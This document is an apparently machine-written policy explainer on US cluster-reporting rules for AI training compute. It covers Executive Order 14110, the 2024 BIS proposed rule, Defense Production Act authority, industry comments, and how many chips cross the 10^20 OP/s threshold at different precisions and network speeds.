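# Reporting large computing clusters as a check on AI training in developers' own data centers

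## Why training on a developer's own chips leaves no outside record

Cluster reporting is a form of AI regulation that requires anyone who holds a large AI computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing capacity to the government. The United States introduced this requirement in October 2023, in the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), and dropped it in January 2025, when President Trump rescinded the order.

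Regulators are interested in computing because they can see it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, whereas a large training effort often needs thousands of specialized chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity. An official can count the chips and measure the power, but finding out what the chips did is harder, and how difficult depends a good deal on who owns them.

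### Measuring a training run

Developers train a model by running a very large amount of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers step by step. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, with each multiplication or addition counted as one operation. The operations run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. One accelerator is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers connect thousands of them over a fast network to form a cluster, a set of machines that can all work on the same training run.

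Manufacturers rate each accelerator by the most operations per second (OP/s) it could perform in theory. A cluster's peak capacity is the sum of its accelerators' ratings. Real workloads fall short of this peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and some chips break down. A workload's utilization is the share of peak capacity it achieves.

Take a cluster of 1,000 accelerators, each rated at 10^15 OP/s. Its peak capacity is 1,000 × 10^15, or 10^18 OP/s. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so at full speed the cluster could perform 2.6 × 10^24 operations in that time. At a utilization of 40 percent, a training run that occupied the whole cluster for the month would come to about 10^24 operations. In general:

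training compute = number of accelerators × rated speed × utilization × time

An inspector with a parts list could walk through the building and establish the number of accelerators and their rated speed. The inspection would not reveal utilization or training time, which depend on how the developer uses the hardware.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "compute budget" for a cluster's computing power multiplied by the time a customer has access to it. The customer may use that budget for one big training run, several small ones, or running a finished model for its users. The total therefore limits the size of any single job but does not show which jobs were run.

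### What a cloud company knows about its customers

Many developers rent accelerators because a building full of them costs a lot up front. To bill these customers, the provider has to know who is using which machines and for how long. Heim and colleagues mapped the resulting records by talking to providers and reading the privacy policies of six, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and specialists such as CoreWeave and Lambda Labs.

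| Kind of record | Examples | Do cloud companies hold it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses, times of access | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type of hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, to keep the service healthy | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
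| Machine measurements | How busy each accelerator and its memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | Typically no, by design | Already out of the provider's sight |

A regulator can get most of what it needs from a cloud customer's bill. Suppose a customer rents 30,000 accelerators on one fast network for three months. Anyone with the invoice can multiply the number of chips by the speed of each and the rental time to find the most computation the customer could have used to train a model on them. The customer can't easily falsify these figures, because the cloud company measures them itself and relies on them to get paid.

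An invoice is somewhat less detailed than a job-level record, which shows who ran a particular workload, on which accelerators, and from when to when, because one rental can cover many jobs. Heim and colleagues judge that a cloud company could probably tell a large training run from other uses if it added the power and network measurements. Cloud companies already hand over records in response to enforceable government requests. An official who doubts a developer's account can therefore ask the cloud company, which kept its books for its own commercial reasons before any dispute arose.

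Developers regard this kind of knowledge as revealing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply computing to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and also compete with it. In a prospectus published in October 2026, ahead of a planned public share sale, Anthropic warned that these companies may "gain insight" into its business and computing requirements (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

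When a developer trains on its own chips, no outside company bills it for the hours, so there is no outside billing record. The developer does have records of each job, because its software has to assign chips to jobs and its engineers use the logs to find faults and waste. But the developer writes and stores those logs and decides how long to keep them, so an official who asks for them gets only the developer's own account of what it ran.

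Outsiders do have other records of a privately owned cluster. The chip maker has sales records, the electricity company has meter readings, and the local planning office has drawings. These are good evidence that the cluster exists and rough evidence of its size, but none of them can be used to identify a training run.

Heim and colleagues proposed treating a firm that supplies computing to itself like any other provider, so that it could not avoid keeping records by calling its use internal. There would still be no second party, because the provider and the customer would be the same company. Heim and colleagues also worry that self-reporting by AI companies may be unreliable because the incentives to obscure results are growing.

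Rental records can be incomplete too, because a developer can spread its work over several suppliers, each of which sees only its own share. Anthropic does this routinely. According to Forlini, it has built software that assigns workloads to chips across its cloud providers, to save money and avoid dependence on one supplier. A regulator who wanted the whole picture would have to combine records from all the suppliers.

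### From hourly rental to full ownership

Few large developers sit purely at one end of the scale, and the outside record gets thinner by degrees as they move toward ownership.

A cloud company that rents out computers by the hour meters their use to bill for it, but a landlord that leases out a data center long term collects rent whether the tenant trains a model, serves its customers or leaves the machines idle. In August 2026, for example, the asset manager Macquarie announced a venture with Anthropic and the investor GIC to build data centers for Anthropic and lease them to it under long-term agreements (Macquarie, 2026).

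*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, in the trade newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), reports that some of Anthropic's contracts for dedicated power and data centers run for 20 years and include take-or-pay payments for computing, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses what it has reserved. An invoice for a fixed sum contains almost no information about the computing jobs that were run. Fuel bills are a partial exception, because the contracts pass fuel costs on to Anthropic. Where gas generators on the site supply the power, the fuel bill should rise and fall with the load, so the operator could at least tell a busy month from a quiet one.

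Some developers instead enter an exclusive partnership with one cloud company. That company still holds usage records and is legally an outsider, but it may not be an independent witness, because these partners often have a financial stake in the developer. Ties can be close even without exclusivity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, have all invested in Anthropic and buy its products.

Full ownership is the far end, where the developer holds the chips and runs the jobs, and the only job-level records are its own.

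### Who owns and who rents in late 2026

SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, is the clearest example of a developer that trains on its own machines. In a May 2026 filing, which the software blogger Willison (2026) quotes, it told prospective investors that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, one of its own data centers. The company is still building, and capital spending in its AI business came to $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

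The May filing also covers agreements under which SpaceX rents capacity across Colossus and Colossus II to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Two developers' work can therefore run at the same site and leave quite different records. Anthropic's use produces a contract, a monthly bill and whatever SpaceX measures on the machines. The record for Grok 5 is one sentence in a filing, which names the model and the place but gives no dates or number of chips. SpaceX does give investors information about capacity. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the third quarter, includes future "nameplate compute" among the figures the company projects, a term that appears to mean much the same as peak capacity.

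Anthropic mainly rents its computing power. According to Global Data Center Hub's reading of the prospectus, it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and calls Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner."

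Anthropic has started to lease chips itself and place them in dedicated buildings that other firms run on its behalf, a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct. The first of these buildings opened in 2026. By the end of June Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and it expects the Direct sites to take a growing share of its investment in computing. It is making this change partly to depend less on suppliers that are also its competitors. The change could also leave fewer cloud companies with records of how Anthropic trains its models. How much the operators of the new buildings can see will probably depend on their contracts.

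Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing to others but also need it for their own AI products, which is why Anthropic warned investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs." When one of them trains a model on its own cloud, it is both supplier and user. Google may also rent computing from SpaceX. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists a reported deal with Google among the reasons SpaceX's AI revenue rose.

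The information on Meta and OpenAI is older. In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited Meta as an example of a company that uses its computing mostly internally, and OpenAI, through its collaboration with Microsoft, as an example of a developer closely tied to a cloud company. Anthropic's position has changed a lot since then, and Meta's and OpenAI's may have too.

### Two duties to report

The 2023 order created two reporting duties. Companies developing powerful general-purpose models, or showing an intent to, had to report on their training activities, security and safety tests once a model passed the model threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster above the cluster threshold (networking of over 100 gigabits per second and a peak capacity of 10^20 OP/s) had to file a capacity report giving its existence, location and total computing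 power. The training compute and peak capacity figures are each about a hundred times those in the small example above. Neither duty is in force today, and the Commerce Department never finished the regulation to implement them.

When a developer has its own chips, a model report is harder for outsiders to check than a capacity report. A model report depends on the developer to disclose what it trained, and the proof is in the developer's own logs. A capacity report covers a large physical object that other people sold, wired and supplied with power, so a false one is more likely to be discovered. But the government learns much less about training from a capacity report. The holder of a cluster had to report that it existed and how large it was, but not who used the machines, for how long or for what.

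## What the order and the proposed rule asked cluster holders to report

Under section 4.2(a)(ii) of the Biden administration's order, the Secretary of Commerce had to require a capacity report from all companies, individuals and other organizations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster.

This clause covered more people than the clause on models, which applied only to current and would-be model developers. The cluster clause also covered holders that did not develop AI, such as universities, cloud companies that trained no models themselves, and investors that bought chips to rent out.

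Of the three verbs, "acquire" covers companies that buy a finished cluster, and "develop" covers companies that build one. "Possess" covers everyone else who has one, including owners whose clusters were running before President Biden signed the order. Without "possess," the government would have heard only about new clusters. But when one company owns the chips and another owns the building, it is hard to say which of them possesses the cluster.

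Cluster holders had to report at least the existence, location and total computing power of each cluster. The word "including" comes before this list, so Commerce could have asked for more.

### The interim definition of a cluster

The order left the exact definition to the Secretary of Commerce, who had to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and update the definition regularly. Section 4.2(b)(ii) supplied an interim version. A cluster counted if it met these conditions:

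- its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter";
- the machines were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s";
- it had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

"Transitively" means that two machines count as connected if data can pass between them through other machines. Few machines in a large cluster are cabled directly to each other, so without this word an owner could have argued that its cluster was many small ones. The speed condition excludes ordinary servers on slower networks, which would make poor training clusters.

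The single-datacenter condition left a gap. A developer with two neighboring buildings, each with a peak capacity of 0.6 × 10^20 OP/s, would have had nothing to report, even if a fast cable let it use their combined 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s for one training run.

The capacity figure is a theoretical maximum, so a cluster would not fall below the threshold just because its chips usually run at 40 percent of their rating. The definition counts both whole-number and decimal arithmetic but does not specify the precision of the numbers. Accelerators work faster with less precise numbers, so the choice of precision affects how much hardware it takes to cross the threshold.

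Section 4.2(c), which deals with foreign customers of American cloud companies, uses the same cluster definition. Commerce had to propose regulations requiring cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could help with malicious hacking. Each report had to identify the customer and disclose the existence of the training run, making it much closer to a job-level record than a capacity report is. It would also have come from an outside party, the cloud company.

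### What the proposed rule changed

Commerce gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys industries that matter to national defense. On September 11, 2024, BIS published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have added section 702.7 to the bureau's survey regulations. The rule's wording on clusters differs from the order's in several places.

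| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies, individuals, other organizations or entities | "Covered U.S. persons" |
| What triggers a report | Acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster | Acquiring, developing or "coming into possession" of a cluster, or planning to within six months |
| Location of the machines | A single data center | No condition |
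| Networking speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Peak capacity | 10^20 OP/s | More than 10^20 OP/s, "without sparsity" |
| A multiplication followed by an addition | No instruction | Two operations |
| Facts owed | Existence, location, total computing power | Notice of the activity, then answers to BIS's questions |

BIS did not explain these changes in the notice. It wrote that it had included the order's technical conditions, but the regulatory text contains the new conditions.

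Dropping the single-datacenter condition would have extended reporting to clusters split between neighboring buildings, provided that the link between them was fast enough. It is unclear how far apart the buildings could be, because the rule kept the phrase "data center networking," which may not cover a cable between two cities. The higher networking speed would have narrowed the reporting requirement. Machines that exchange data at 200 gigabits per second could form a reportable cluster under the order but not under the proposed rule, however many there were.

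"Without sparsity" excludes a speedup that some accelerators get by skipping multiplications by zero when many of a model's numbers are zero. Manufacturers often quote a second rating that includes this speedup and is twice as high. Suppose a cluster's ratings add up to 1.6 × 10^20 OP/s with the speedup and 0.8 × 10^20 without it. The order does not specify which figure to use. The proposed rule uses the lower one, which is below the threshold, so the owner would not have to report the cluster.

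The instruction on multiplying and adding keeps owners from understating their capacity. Training consists largely of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, which accelerators do in one step. BIS followed the industry convention and counted that step as two operations. An owner who counted it as one would report half the capacity.

The proposed rule replaced the order's "possess" with "coming into possession", which happens once rather than lasting as long as the owner keeps the cluster. Read literally, the rule would have required a company to report a cluster while planning, building or buying it, but not while running it. An owner that had finished its cluster before the rule took effect might never have had to report it.

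BIS's introduction to the rule, however, suggests that companies would also have to report clusters already in use. BIS wrote that companies that "have developed" large clusters would have to submit information every quarter for as long as they met the reporting requirements. Courts generally give a regulation's wording more weight than the agency's introduction to it, so BIS would have needed to change the wording if it wanted these reports.

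The limit to "covered U.S. persons" is also new. The term includes US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and any individual located in the United States. The duty to report would have depended on who owned the cluster, regardless of where the machines were. An American company would have had to report a cluster it owned in Norway. A company registered abroad that directly owned a cluster in Texas apparently would not, unless it held the cluster through an American subsidiary. An American company might have avoided reporting an overseas cluster by putting it in a subsidiary formed under foreign law, since the definition mentions foreign branches but not foreign subsidiaries.

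### Quarterly notices and follow-up questions

A covered company would first have had to email BIS each quarter, on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, about any "applicable activities" planned for the next six months. These were training runs above the model threshold and the acquisition or development of clusters above the cluster threshold.

Each notice covered the next six months and notices were due every three months, so most new clusters would have appeared in at least two notices before they opened. A company that expected to switch on a cluster on September 1 would have listed it on April 15 and again on July 15. The government would have learned of a planned cluster months before a training run on it could begin, and before electricity readings or cloud bills could have provided any evidence of it.

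BIS would then have sent the company a set of questions, with 30 calendar days to answer. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to correct it. If BIS asked for clarification, the company would have had seven days to respond, and could have asked for an extension.

After filing a notice, a company with nothing new to report had to confirm this by email for each of the next seven quarters. If the notice covered the first quarter of 2025, the last confirmation would have been due on January 15, 2027. The company could then stop reporting until it had another applicable activity. On the literal reading of "coming into possession," it could stop even if its cluster was still running at full capacity.

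The regulation listed topics that BIS's questions had to address:

- activities related to training powerful models, and the security measures that protect the training;
- who owns and holds the finished model's weights (the internal numbers that training produces), and how they protect them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous;
- other information about the safety and reliability of models, or about activities or risks of concern to national security.

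None of these topics is about a cluster's location or capacity, the facts that the order specifically required. The last topic could be read to include clusters, and BIS could ask about matters outside the list, so it could have asked for both facts and presumably would have. But the regulation left this to the bureau's discretion. An owner that trained no models would have received questions about training, weights and red-teaming that it could not answer, and could not have learned from the regulation what it would have to disclose about its machines.

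The same discretion would have let BIS ask for much more than the order's minimum. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the open-ended list would give the bureau "extremely broad and flexible information-gathering capabilities" (Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*). BIS could have asked a developer which jobs ran on its cluster and when, but it did not commit to asking, and the answers would still have come from the developer's own logs.

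### The January 2024 survey

The order gave Commerce 90 days to begin requiring reports, which is very little time to write a regulation and take public comments on it. BIS instead used its existing power to send surveys. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop powerful models.

In the Federal Register notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the survey collected information under section 4.2(a) as a whole, which includes the clause on clusters. But BIS had chosen the recipients using the clause on models. Its survey regulations required "every person who receives a survey" to answer, and the order instructed the Secretary of Commerce, who still had to impose the requirement on anyone else. An owner that developed no models and received no survey therefore seems to have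 had no duty in practice to report its cluster.

BIS has not named the survey's recipients. They probably included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop models as well as renting out machines. BIS may well have missed universities, investors and cloud companies that only rent out chips, all of which the cluster clause covered and the model clause did not. The gap was less serious for developers training on their own chips, because the survey was intended for developers and BIS had a chance to ask them about their hardware.

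It is unclear how much BIS did ask about hardware. A comment by the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, discusses the survey's questions on performance benchmarks and model evaluations, and recommends changes to how BIS asks about outside evaluators and about pausing development (SIIA (2024)). These topics all concern models, which may mean that BIS asked little about hardware. But the association was writing about what its members wanted changed, so it may have left out a simple question about clusters.

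The survey was a one-time exercise, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later called a "pilot survey" in its press release on the rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Under the proposed rule, companies that had answered the survey in full would have had to report only additions and changes. For owners outside AI development, the duty to report would effectively have begun with the rule, because they would have had to report whether or not BIS had heard of them.

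### The Defense Production Act

Congress had not passed a law on AI clusters, so the Biden administration relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that helps the government ensure industry can supply the national defense. Section 705 (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) allows the President to obtain information, require people to keep records, and inspect books, premises and property as necessary to administer the Act. In 2003, Congress added a sentence stating that this power covers studies of what American industry can do to support the national defense. BIS received this power by delegation.

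The statute therefore gives the government stronger tools than the proposed rule used. Officials could in principle have required developers to keep records of their large training jobs and then sent inspectors to compare the records with the machines. Before using Section 705, however, officials must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data.

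BIS wanted the cluster reports to help the government plan for defense needs. It argued that the armed forces and their suppliers would need powerful AI models in military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software. The government therefore had to know how many American companies were developing such models, planned to develop them, or had the "computing hardware necessary" to do so. BIS treated a cluster as a sign of industrial capability and did not propose using capacity reports to test what developers said about their training runs.

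If a company refused to answer, BIS could issue a subpoena and the government could ask a federal court to enforce it. Anyone who willfully failed to comply faced a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford a cluster of this size, so deterrence would have depended mainly on the threat of prison and a court order. An owner that made an honest mistake about its capacity would not have faced these penalties, because they applied only to willful failures.

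Information that companies gave BIS was confidential. The bureau could publish it only if a senior Commerce official decided that keeping it secret was against the interest of national defense. An employee who willfully leaked it faced the same penalties as a company that refused to answer. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to disclose sensitive plans, but it would also have kept chip suppliers, power companies and independent researchers from comparing a capacity report with what they knew about the site.

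Under the existing survey regulations, a private confidentiality agreement does not excuse anyone from answering, so a data center owner could not refuse by citing a promise to its tenant. The regulations also allow BIS to exempt a company that has been in business for less than a year. If that exemption had carried over to the new section, a company set up to own one new cluster could have asked for it.

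### Whether the Act reaches this far

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, asked BIS to withdraw the rule. It argued that the Defense Production Act is an emergency power and AI is not an emergency, that the reporting would go on indefinitely, and that the requirements would slow innovation and put companies' secrets at risk. Several prominent Republican officials had also called the order's use of the Act unlawful.

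The critics were right that BIS was doing something new. As Bullock explains, the government had mainly used section 705 for one-off studies of particular industries, each ending in a long written assessment. BIS did one such study of the AI industry in 1994. The proposed rule would have made reporting permanent, with questions that could change as AI did. The power itself had already drawn an objection from President George H. W. Bush, who said when he signed a renewal of the Act in 1992 that he opposed using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data from American companies.

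Bullock nevertheless thought a legal challenge would be weak. Section 705 contains no rule against continuous surveys. Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defense to include critical infrastructure, homeland security, energy and space. Presidents of both parties have also used the Act for purposes far removed from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis. Bullock also cited the former federal judge Jamie Baker, who considered the section's authority strong but expected controversy if the government used it on AI companies.

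Bullock's argument fits the wording of the statute better than the opposing one, and it is stronger for clusters than for models. A list of who owns large computing facilities, where they are and how much computing power they have resembles the ordinary surveys of industrial capacity that section 705 mentions. A request for the results of a company's safety tests is less like such a survey. No court ever ruled on the question. Bullock expected that any lawsuit would have to come from a leading AI company subject to the rule, and none of the companies that commented objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic wanted reports every six months, more time to answer and secure handling of the information. OpenAI wanted standard questions and limits on how the government could use the answers.

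### What companies and researchers told BIS about clusters

Most of the public comments were about models or about paperwork in general. The main question about clusters was whether an owner had to keep reporting one that it had already reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and SIIA asked BIS to clarify this. So did CCIA, a trade group for computer, internet and telecommunications companies, in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*. CCIA suggested that the owner only confirm that the cluster was still operating.

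BIS had largely answered this in its introduction to the rule, where it promised that a company with no changes since its last report could send "a simple notification to that effect." The regulation itself did not include that option. It only allowed a company to state that it had no applicable activities, which an owner running a large cluster might reasonably hesitate to sign.

CCIA's suggestion would also have helped the government, because regular confirmation that a cluster still existed would have kept the list of large clusters up to date after the seven quarters ended. It would not have added any information about how the owner was using the machines.

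All three associations thought quarterly reporting was too frequent. The Chamber wanted annual reports, and the other two would have accepted reports every six months or every year. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer follow-up questions. BIS defended the quarterly schedule by arguing that the government needed timely information and that fixed dates would help companies plan. With annual notices and the same six-month look-ahead, a company could have planned, built and switched on a cluster between two reports.

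The associations also disputed BIS's estimate that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the work. BIS thought the rule would cover at most 15 companies, so the associations calculated about 333 hours each. The Chamber called this the maximum BIS expected per company, but it is the minimum, since the same total split among five companies would be 1,000 hours each. More usefully, the Chamber said a company would have to involve the teams that run its computing infrastructure, test its models, and forecast how much computing its customers will need. A cloud company needs that forecast to say what it will build in the next six months.

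BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on collecting and storing it. CCIA and SIIA objected to collecting it by email. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately does not help if an intruder has access to the inbox. The associations also wanted BIS to state clearly that the reports would be exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. These concerns are reasonable, since a file with the location and capacity of every large AI cluster in the country would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

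The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, supported collecting information about the AI industry but objected to using computing power to decide who had to report. It argued that BIS should use measures of performance instead, because a model trained with less computing can be more dangerous than one trained with more. This objection is serious for the model threshold but much weaker for clusters, because a cluster has no dangerous abilities of its own to measure, and its computing power is what the government wanted to know. Other commenters included the model-sharing company Hugging Face (2024) and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The institute proposed a chip registry to track large concentrations of hardware (Chaudhry's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (2024)).

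### After the rescission

The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, and BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump took office on January 20, 2025. That day he revoked Executive Order 14110 and dozens of other Biden-era orders. The revoking order, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), also instructed the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. Trump confirmed the revocation to Congress that March in a letter printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

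The revocation removed the instruction to collect capacity reports, but it did not automatically withdraw the proposed rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported in September that the Commerce Department's spring 2025 list of planned regulations still had the rule under "Final Rule Stage."

This was weak evidence that the administration meant to adopt the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* explains that agencies use that heading for any final action they expect to take within 12 months. Dropping a proposal could be such an action. The entry was also left over from an earlier list. BIS appears to have published neither a final version nor a withdrawal since then. The survey regulations in the online Code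 of Federal Regulations (*Title 15 Commerce and Foreign Trade*) still end at section 702.6, so the proposed section 702.7 has not become law.

The authority in Section 705 does not depend on either president's order and lasts until two years after the Defense Production Act is no longer in force. An administration that wanted capacity reports again could therefore send out another survey without a new law.

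BIS has not published the answers to the January 2024 survey, and it does not appear to have announced whether it kept, used or destroyed them. The confidentiality rules survived the order's revocation because they come from the statute. Any capacity figures developers supplied in 2024 are therefore still secret, and outsiders cannot check them against the clusters those companies have built.

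## How much hardware crosses the threshold

The cluster threshold is a speed, 10^20 OP/s. To find out how many chips would trigger reporting, an owner would have divided 10^20 by the manufacturer's rating for one of its accelerators. The result could range from about 2,900 chips to about 320,000, depending on the accelerator and the precision of the arithmetic.

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Sixteen bits can represent about 65,000 values, eight bits only 256, and four bits 16. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and require the chip to move less data, so it can perform more operations per second. Manufacturers therefore publish a separate speed rating for each precision.

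| Accelerator | Chips needed at 16-bit | Chips needed at 8-bit | Chips needed at 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 320,500 (312) | 160,300 (624) | 80,100 (1,248) |
| Nvidia H100 | 101,100 (989) | 50,500 (1,979) | No rating |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 44,400 (2,250) | 22,200 (4,500) | 11,100 (9,000) |
| Nvidia Rubin | 25,000 (4,000) | 5,700 (17,500) | 2,900 (35,000) |
| Google TPU7x (Ironwood) | 43,300 (2,307) | 21,700 (4,614) | No rating |
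| Amazon Trainium3 | 149,000 (671) | 39,700 (2,517) | 39,700 (2,517) |

The numbers in parentheses are "dense" ratings in trillions of operations per second, which leave out the speedup from skipping zeros. The A100 row comes from Nvidia's datasheet and the B200 row from Nvidia's page on its eight-GPU boards. Nvidia's H100 datasheet gives the 16-bit and 8-bit ratings only with the speedup included. The ratings without it are half as high, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page, a guide to the chips in the university's own cluster. The next two sets of ratings come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* and AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture*. Those for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, come from the hardware news site Wccftech.

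A fixed threshold covers more owners as chips improve. At 16-bit precision, one Rubin GPU does the work of almost 13 A100s. But the improvement is uneven, because manufacturers have put much of their recent effort into low-precision arithmetic. By AWS's ratings, an owner that replaced every Trainium2 with a Trainium3 would nearly double its 8-bit capacity but barely raise its 16-bit capacity (from 667 to 671 teraFLOP/s per chip).

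### One cluster, several capacities

A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak capacity of 100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14, or 9.89 × 10^19 OP/s, at the dense 16-bit rating. That is about 1 percent short of the threshold, and another 140 eight-GPU servers would take the cluster over it. At the dense 8-bit rating, the same machines have a capacity of 1.98 × 10^20 OP/s, about twice the threshold. If the owner also counts the speedup from sparsity, the 8-bit figure doubles to 3.96 × 10^20 OP/s.

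The order doesn't specify precision or sparsity, and its wording is ambiguous. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the highest rating on the datasheet, while "for training AI" suggests the rating at whatever precision developers use to train, which has been changing. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes an experimental language model trained mostly in 16-bit arithmetic in December 2024. Nvidia now lists 8-bit and 4-bit training ratings for its Rubin systems, which hold 72 GPUs per rack. Reaching the threshold would take 40 Rubin racks at the 4-bit training rating, 80 at 8-bit and 348 at 16-bit.

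Google's newest training chip, the TPU 8t, raises the same difficulty in a single product. Google sells it in "superpods" of 9,600 chips, each rated at 12.6 × 10^15 OP/s in 4-bit arithmetic (Gupta and Mugazambi 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* puts the total at 121 exaflops, or 1.21 × 10^20 OP/s, so one superpod is over the threshold. Gupta and Mugazambi write that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the chip's throughput, so at 8-bit precision the superpod should reach only about 6 × 10^19 OP/s, which is below the threshold and would not have to be reported.

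*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates how many chips Brazil and Mexico would each need to train their own models. It rates the H100 at 2,000 trillion OP/s in 8-bit precision but the A100 at 312 trillion in 16-bit, which makes the H100 look 6.4 times as fast. With both chips at 16-bit, the ratio is 3.2, the figure given in *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modeling AI hardware. Two cluster owners who chose different precisions in good faith could likewise file capacity reports that aren't comparable.

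The proposed rule settled how to treat sparsity, which raises some chips' ratings more than others'. Sparsity doubles the H100's rating and nearly quadruples Trainium3's 16-bit rating.

BIS did not specify a numerical precision. It also kept the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations," meaning whole-number or decimal arithmetic, without saying which rating an owner should use when a chip's two ratings differ. The two used to be fairly close, but on Rubin the 8-bit decimal rating is 70 times the 8-bit whole-number rating, because Nvidia has largely dropped whole-number arithmetic from its newest designs. The sensible reading is that an owner should use the higher rating, but the text doesn't require it.

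BIS could have closed the gap by naming a precision. It could also have multiplied each rating by the number of bits it was measured at, as it does in its export controls on chips. For the H100, this gives almost the same result at 16-bit (989 × 16 = 15,824) as at 8-bit (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). But Rubin's 16-bit product is less than half its 8-bit product, so BIS would still have had to tell owners to use the larger one.

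### What has to run at 100 gigabits per second

A cluster's machines also had to be "transitively connected" by data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) under the order, or over 300 Gbit/s under the proposed rule. Machines could be connected through other machines, as long as every link in the chain was fast enough. Two halls of accelerators joined only by a slow link would count as two clusters.

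Neither text specifies whether to measure the speed per chip, per cable or per machine. These speeds can all differ because a server typically holds four or eight accelerators and several network cards, and the choice determines the outcome in several real cases.

| Network | Gbit/s per chip | Gbit/s per machine |
|---|---|---|
| A100 generation (HDR InfiniBand) | 200 | 1,600 |
| H100 generation (NDR InfiniBand) | 400 | 3,200 |
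| Google TPU v5p, data center network | 50 | 200 |
| Google TPU7x (Ironwood), data center network | 100 | 400 |

InfiniBand is a fast type of network common in AI clusters. In the performance comparisons on its H100 datasheet, Nvidia used HDR InfiniBand (200 Gbit/s per link) for the A100 cluster and NDR (400 Gbit/s) for the H100 cluster. The table assumes eight GPUs per machine and one network card per GPU. The TPU figures come from Google Cloud and are for machines with four chips.

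The H100 generation passes both the order's test and the proposed rule's, whether speed is measured by chip, link or machine. The A100 generation passes the order's test but fails the proposed rule's if speed is measured by chip or link. BIS may have raised the speed to 300 Gbit/s to exclude older hardware, though it gave no explanation. If speed is measured by machine, A100 clusters pass easily, and the change would have had little effect on them.

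Whether a cluster crosses the threshold also depends on whether its owner counts network traffic in one direction or both. Nvidia lists the networking of its eight-GPU B200 board as 0.8 terabytes per second, or 800 Gbit/s per GPU, which appears to count both directions on a 400 Gbit/s card. An owner who counted an A100's card this way would get 400 Gbit/s instead of 200 and would be over the proposed rule's threshold.

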